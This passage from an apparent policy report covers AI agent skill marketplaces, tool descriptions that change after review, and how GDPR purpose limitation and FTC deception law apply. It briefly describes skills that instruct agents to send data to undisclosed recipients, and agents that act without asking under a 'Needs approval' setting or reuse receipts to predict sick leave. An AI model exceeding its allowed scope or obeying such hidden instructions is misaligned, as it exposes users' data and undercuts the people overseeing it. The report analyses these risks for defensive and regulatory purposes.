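A skill marketplace could send similar notices. For example, it could tell the developer of the receipt skill that hardly any similar skills contact their developers' servers. It would first need a reliable list of what each skill accesses, either from a manifest or from its own analysis of the files.

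The comparison would have the same weakness as on Android, since it treats whatever most publishers do as normal. It would also be easier to manipulate. Peddinti and colleagues thought that developers had little reason to publish many similar apps to make a permission look ordinary, because only the app's developer saw the notice. If a marketplace showed its findings to users, publishers would have a reason, and they could use a language model to write hundreds of similar skills with little effort.

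Agent registries started with much lighter checks than Google's. When the official MCP registry opened in September 2025, it verified that publishers controlled the names they registered under and left code scanning to others. Verifying names makes it harder to impersonate a well-known company, but a verified publisher can still give a false description. Popularity is no substitute for review either, since about half of ClawHub's most downloaded skills had mismatches.

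Registries also have less power than Google's store. Anyone can copy a skill's files from a website, so a publisher rejected by one registry can easily distribute the skill elsewhere. The agent's vendor is better placed to require a check, because every skill has to pass through the vendor's software to have any effect.

### When a tool changes after approval

A review covers one version of a tool, but the publisher can later rewrite the description, change the code, or alter a remote service that the code relies on. An MCP server sends its descriptions to the agent's software when the two connect, so the operator of a remote server can change them without the user installing anything. Honest publishers can also leave a description inaccurate by forgetting to update it when the tool changes.

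| Safeguard | How it works | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Version pinning | The agent loads only the exact files that someone reviewed | Changes on remote servers; delayed security fixes |
| Signing | A cryptographic signature identifies the publisher and reveals later tampering | A harmful update that the publisher signs |
| Renewed approval | Someone reviews each new version before the agent loads it | Careless reviews; changes on remote servers |
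| Continuous monitoring | Software records what the tool does on every run | Harm before anyone notices; what a server does with the data |

Pinning is the strongest protection for a skill that runs entirely on the user's computer. The agent's software computes a fingerprint of the approved files and refuses to load them if the fingerprint changes. It can do the same with the descriptions from a remote server. But if the company behind a hosted receipt reader starts selling the images, none of the four safeguards will detect it, because the description, the tool calls and the destination all stay the same.

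Requiring renewed approval would give publishers a reason to request everything at the start, as Android's rule for updates did. Approving every update by hand would also bring back habituation. As with Progent's policy changes, an update could instead take effect automatically unless it expands the declared scope. The software would have to enforce that scope, or a publisher could add an undeclared use of the data.

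Monitoring is needed to catch what the other methods miss, and it has to record the authority behind each action as well as the action itself. Koon (2026), in *Trust by design*, argues that people need to be able to verify both. A log that records only that an email was sent does not show whether the user asked for it, a skill's instructions required it, or the model chose to send it without being told to.

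### Purpose limitation

That distinction also matters in law. Article 5 of the GDPR allows an organization to collect personal data only for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and generally prohibits later uses that are incompatible with them. To judge whether a new use is compatible, the organization must consider how the original and new purposes are related, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data are and how the new use could affect people. These factors overlap with the parameters of contextual integrity. Article 5 also requires data to be "limited to what is necessary in relation to the purposes".

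Suppose an employer deploys an agent to process expense claims, and the agent decides on its own to use pharmacy receipts to predict who will take sick leave. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces a nearly identical law, published a report on agents in January 2026. The report's main chapter, *Data protection and privacy risks*, says that an agent's autonomy does not reduce its owner's responsibility. Organizations may not have full control over what an agent does, but they choose whether to deploy it and how much risk to accept. On this view, the employer is responsible for the prediction.

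The answer is less clear when several companies are involved. The GDPR distinguishes a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from a processor, which acts on the controller's behalf. The ICO's list of new risks includes how these roles are divided among the companies that supply an agent. The law also exempts purely personal activities, so someone who totals their own receipts has no duties under it, although the companies that receive the data may.

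Open-ended agents also pose a fundamental challenge to the idea of a specified purpose, according to Minssen and colleagues in *When 'agentic AI' meets data protection law* (September 2026), because such agents create their own workflows while the law assumes that someone can state a purpose in advance. The ICO warns that organizations could set purposes too broadly to cover everything an agent might do. It also says they should not give an agent access to information merely because it might be useful later, and it likens the tools for managing access to the principle of least privilege. Some of the companies and experts it consulted disagreed, arguing that wide access from the start helps an agent learn and perform better.

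The conflict is smaller if each request counts as a purpose of its own. A request like "total June's receipts" is specific enough for a company to limit the agent's access to match, whereas "help the user with anything" specifies almost nothing. A policy that a model writes for each task, as in Conseca, could serve as a record of that purpose. This would not help with a request as vague as "sort out my finances". The ICO's report is also early thinking rather than settled guidance.

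Other authorities are taking similar steps. The Global Privacy Assembly, an international forum of data protection authorities, adopted a resolution on agentic AI in November 2026 (CNIL, *AI and Education*). The Council of Europe drafted privacy guidelines that cover agents and planned to adopt them that month, according to Rijo's *Council of Europe drafts privacy rules for AI chatbots and agents* (2026).

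### Deception

American consumer law starts from what a company told its customers. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices, and in December 2013 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled a case under it over Brightest Flashlight Free, a phone app that users had downloaded tens of millions of times. The app turned on a phone's lights. According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Goldenshores Technologies, LLC*, it also sent the phone's precise location and a permanent identifier to advertising networks and others.

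The first of the complaint's two charges concerns an omission. The privacy policy listed several uses of data, such as software updates and product support, but left out the sharing with advertisers, which would have mattered to people deciding whether to install the app. Android's permission list did not make up for the omission, because it showed that the app could access the location but not that other companies would receive it. An accurate list of permissions is therefore not a full defense against a charge of deception.

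The second charge concerns the license agreement that users saw when they first opened the app. It offered the choices "Accept" and "Refuse", but the app was already sending their data while they read it, so refusing could not prevent the collection.

According to the FTC, the final order prohibits the company and its owner from misrepresenting how they collect and share data or how much control users have, and it requires a disclosure at the moment of use. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception of this kind, but it can seek penalties if the company later violates the order.

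The same reasoning would apply fairly directly to a skill that instructs an agent to send data to an undisclosed recipient. The publisher wrote the instructions, so it would matter little that an agent carried them out. The FTC does not have to prove that a company meant to mislead, so the law is also relevant to careless publishers.

If the model produced the action without instruction from the skill, the skill's description may be entirely true. What matters then is what the agent's vendor promised, and the charge about the "Refuse" button is the closer precedent. A vendor that offers a setting called "Needs approval" tells users that the agent will ask before acting. If the agent acts without asking, the setting resembles the "Refuse" button, though a regulator would still have to show that the difference between the promise and the agent's behavior mattered to users. The unsent email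 draft that Michael and Roesner observed might not meet that standard.

The two laws also treat broad declarations differently. Deception law mainly compares observed behavior with the declared scope, so a publisher can lower its risk by disclosing everything it might do. Article 5 compares the use of data with what the purpose requires, so disclosing more uses of data does not make them necessary.

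### Matching the consequence to the falsehood

Carelessness seems to explain most false descriptions, so many do not call for punishment. When a skill's description claims a feature that doesn't exist, a store can notify the publisher, set a deadline for a correction and display a warning in the meantime. Removing every such skill could do more harm than good, since even faulty skills can help agents.

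Undeclared data transfers or credential use justify a faster response, because the task still succeeds and the user has no reason to suspect anything. A store should suspend the package until the publisher explains the behavior, and notify the people who installed it. Removing the listing does not disable installed copies, so the agent's vendor would have to block those.

An automated finding should only start this process. At DCIChecker's error rate, for example, about 76 of the 1,907 tools it flagged would have accurate descriptions. Their publishers would need a way to appeal, as Tasker's developer did. Legal action makes most sense against publishers who deceive users deliberately or keep making a false claim after a warning.

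If the agent improvised the action, the vendor or employer has to reduce what the agent can access or require approval for that kind of action, because correcting the skill's description won't prevent a repeat.
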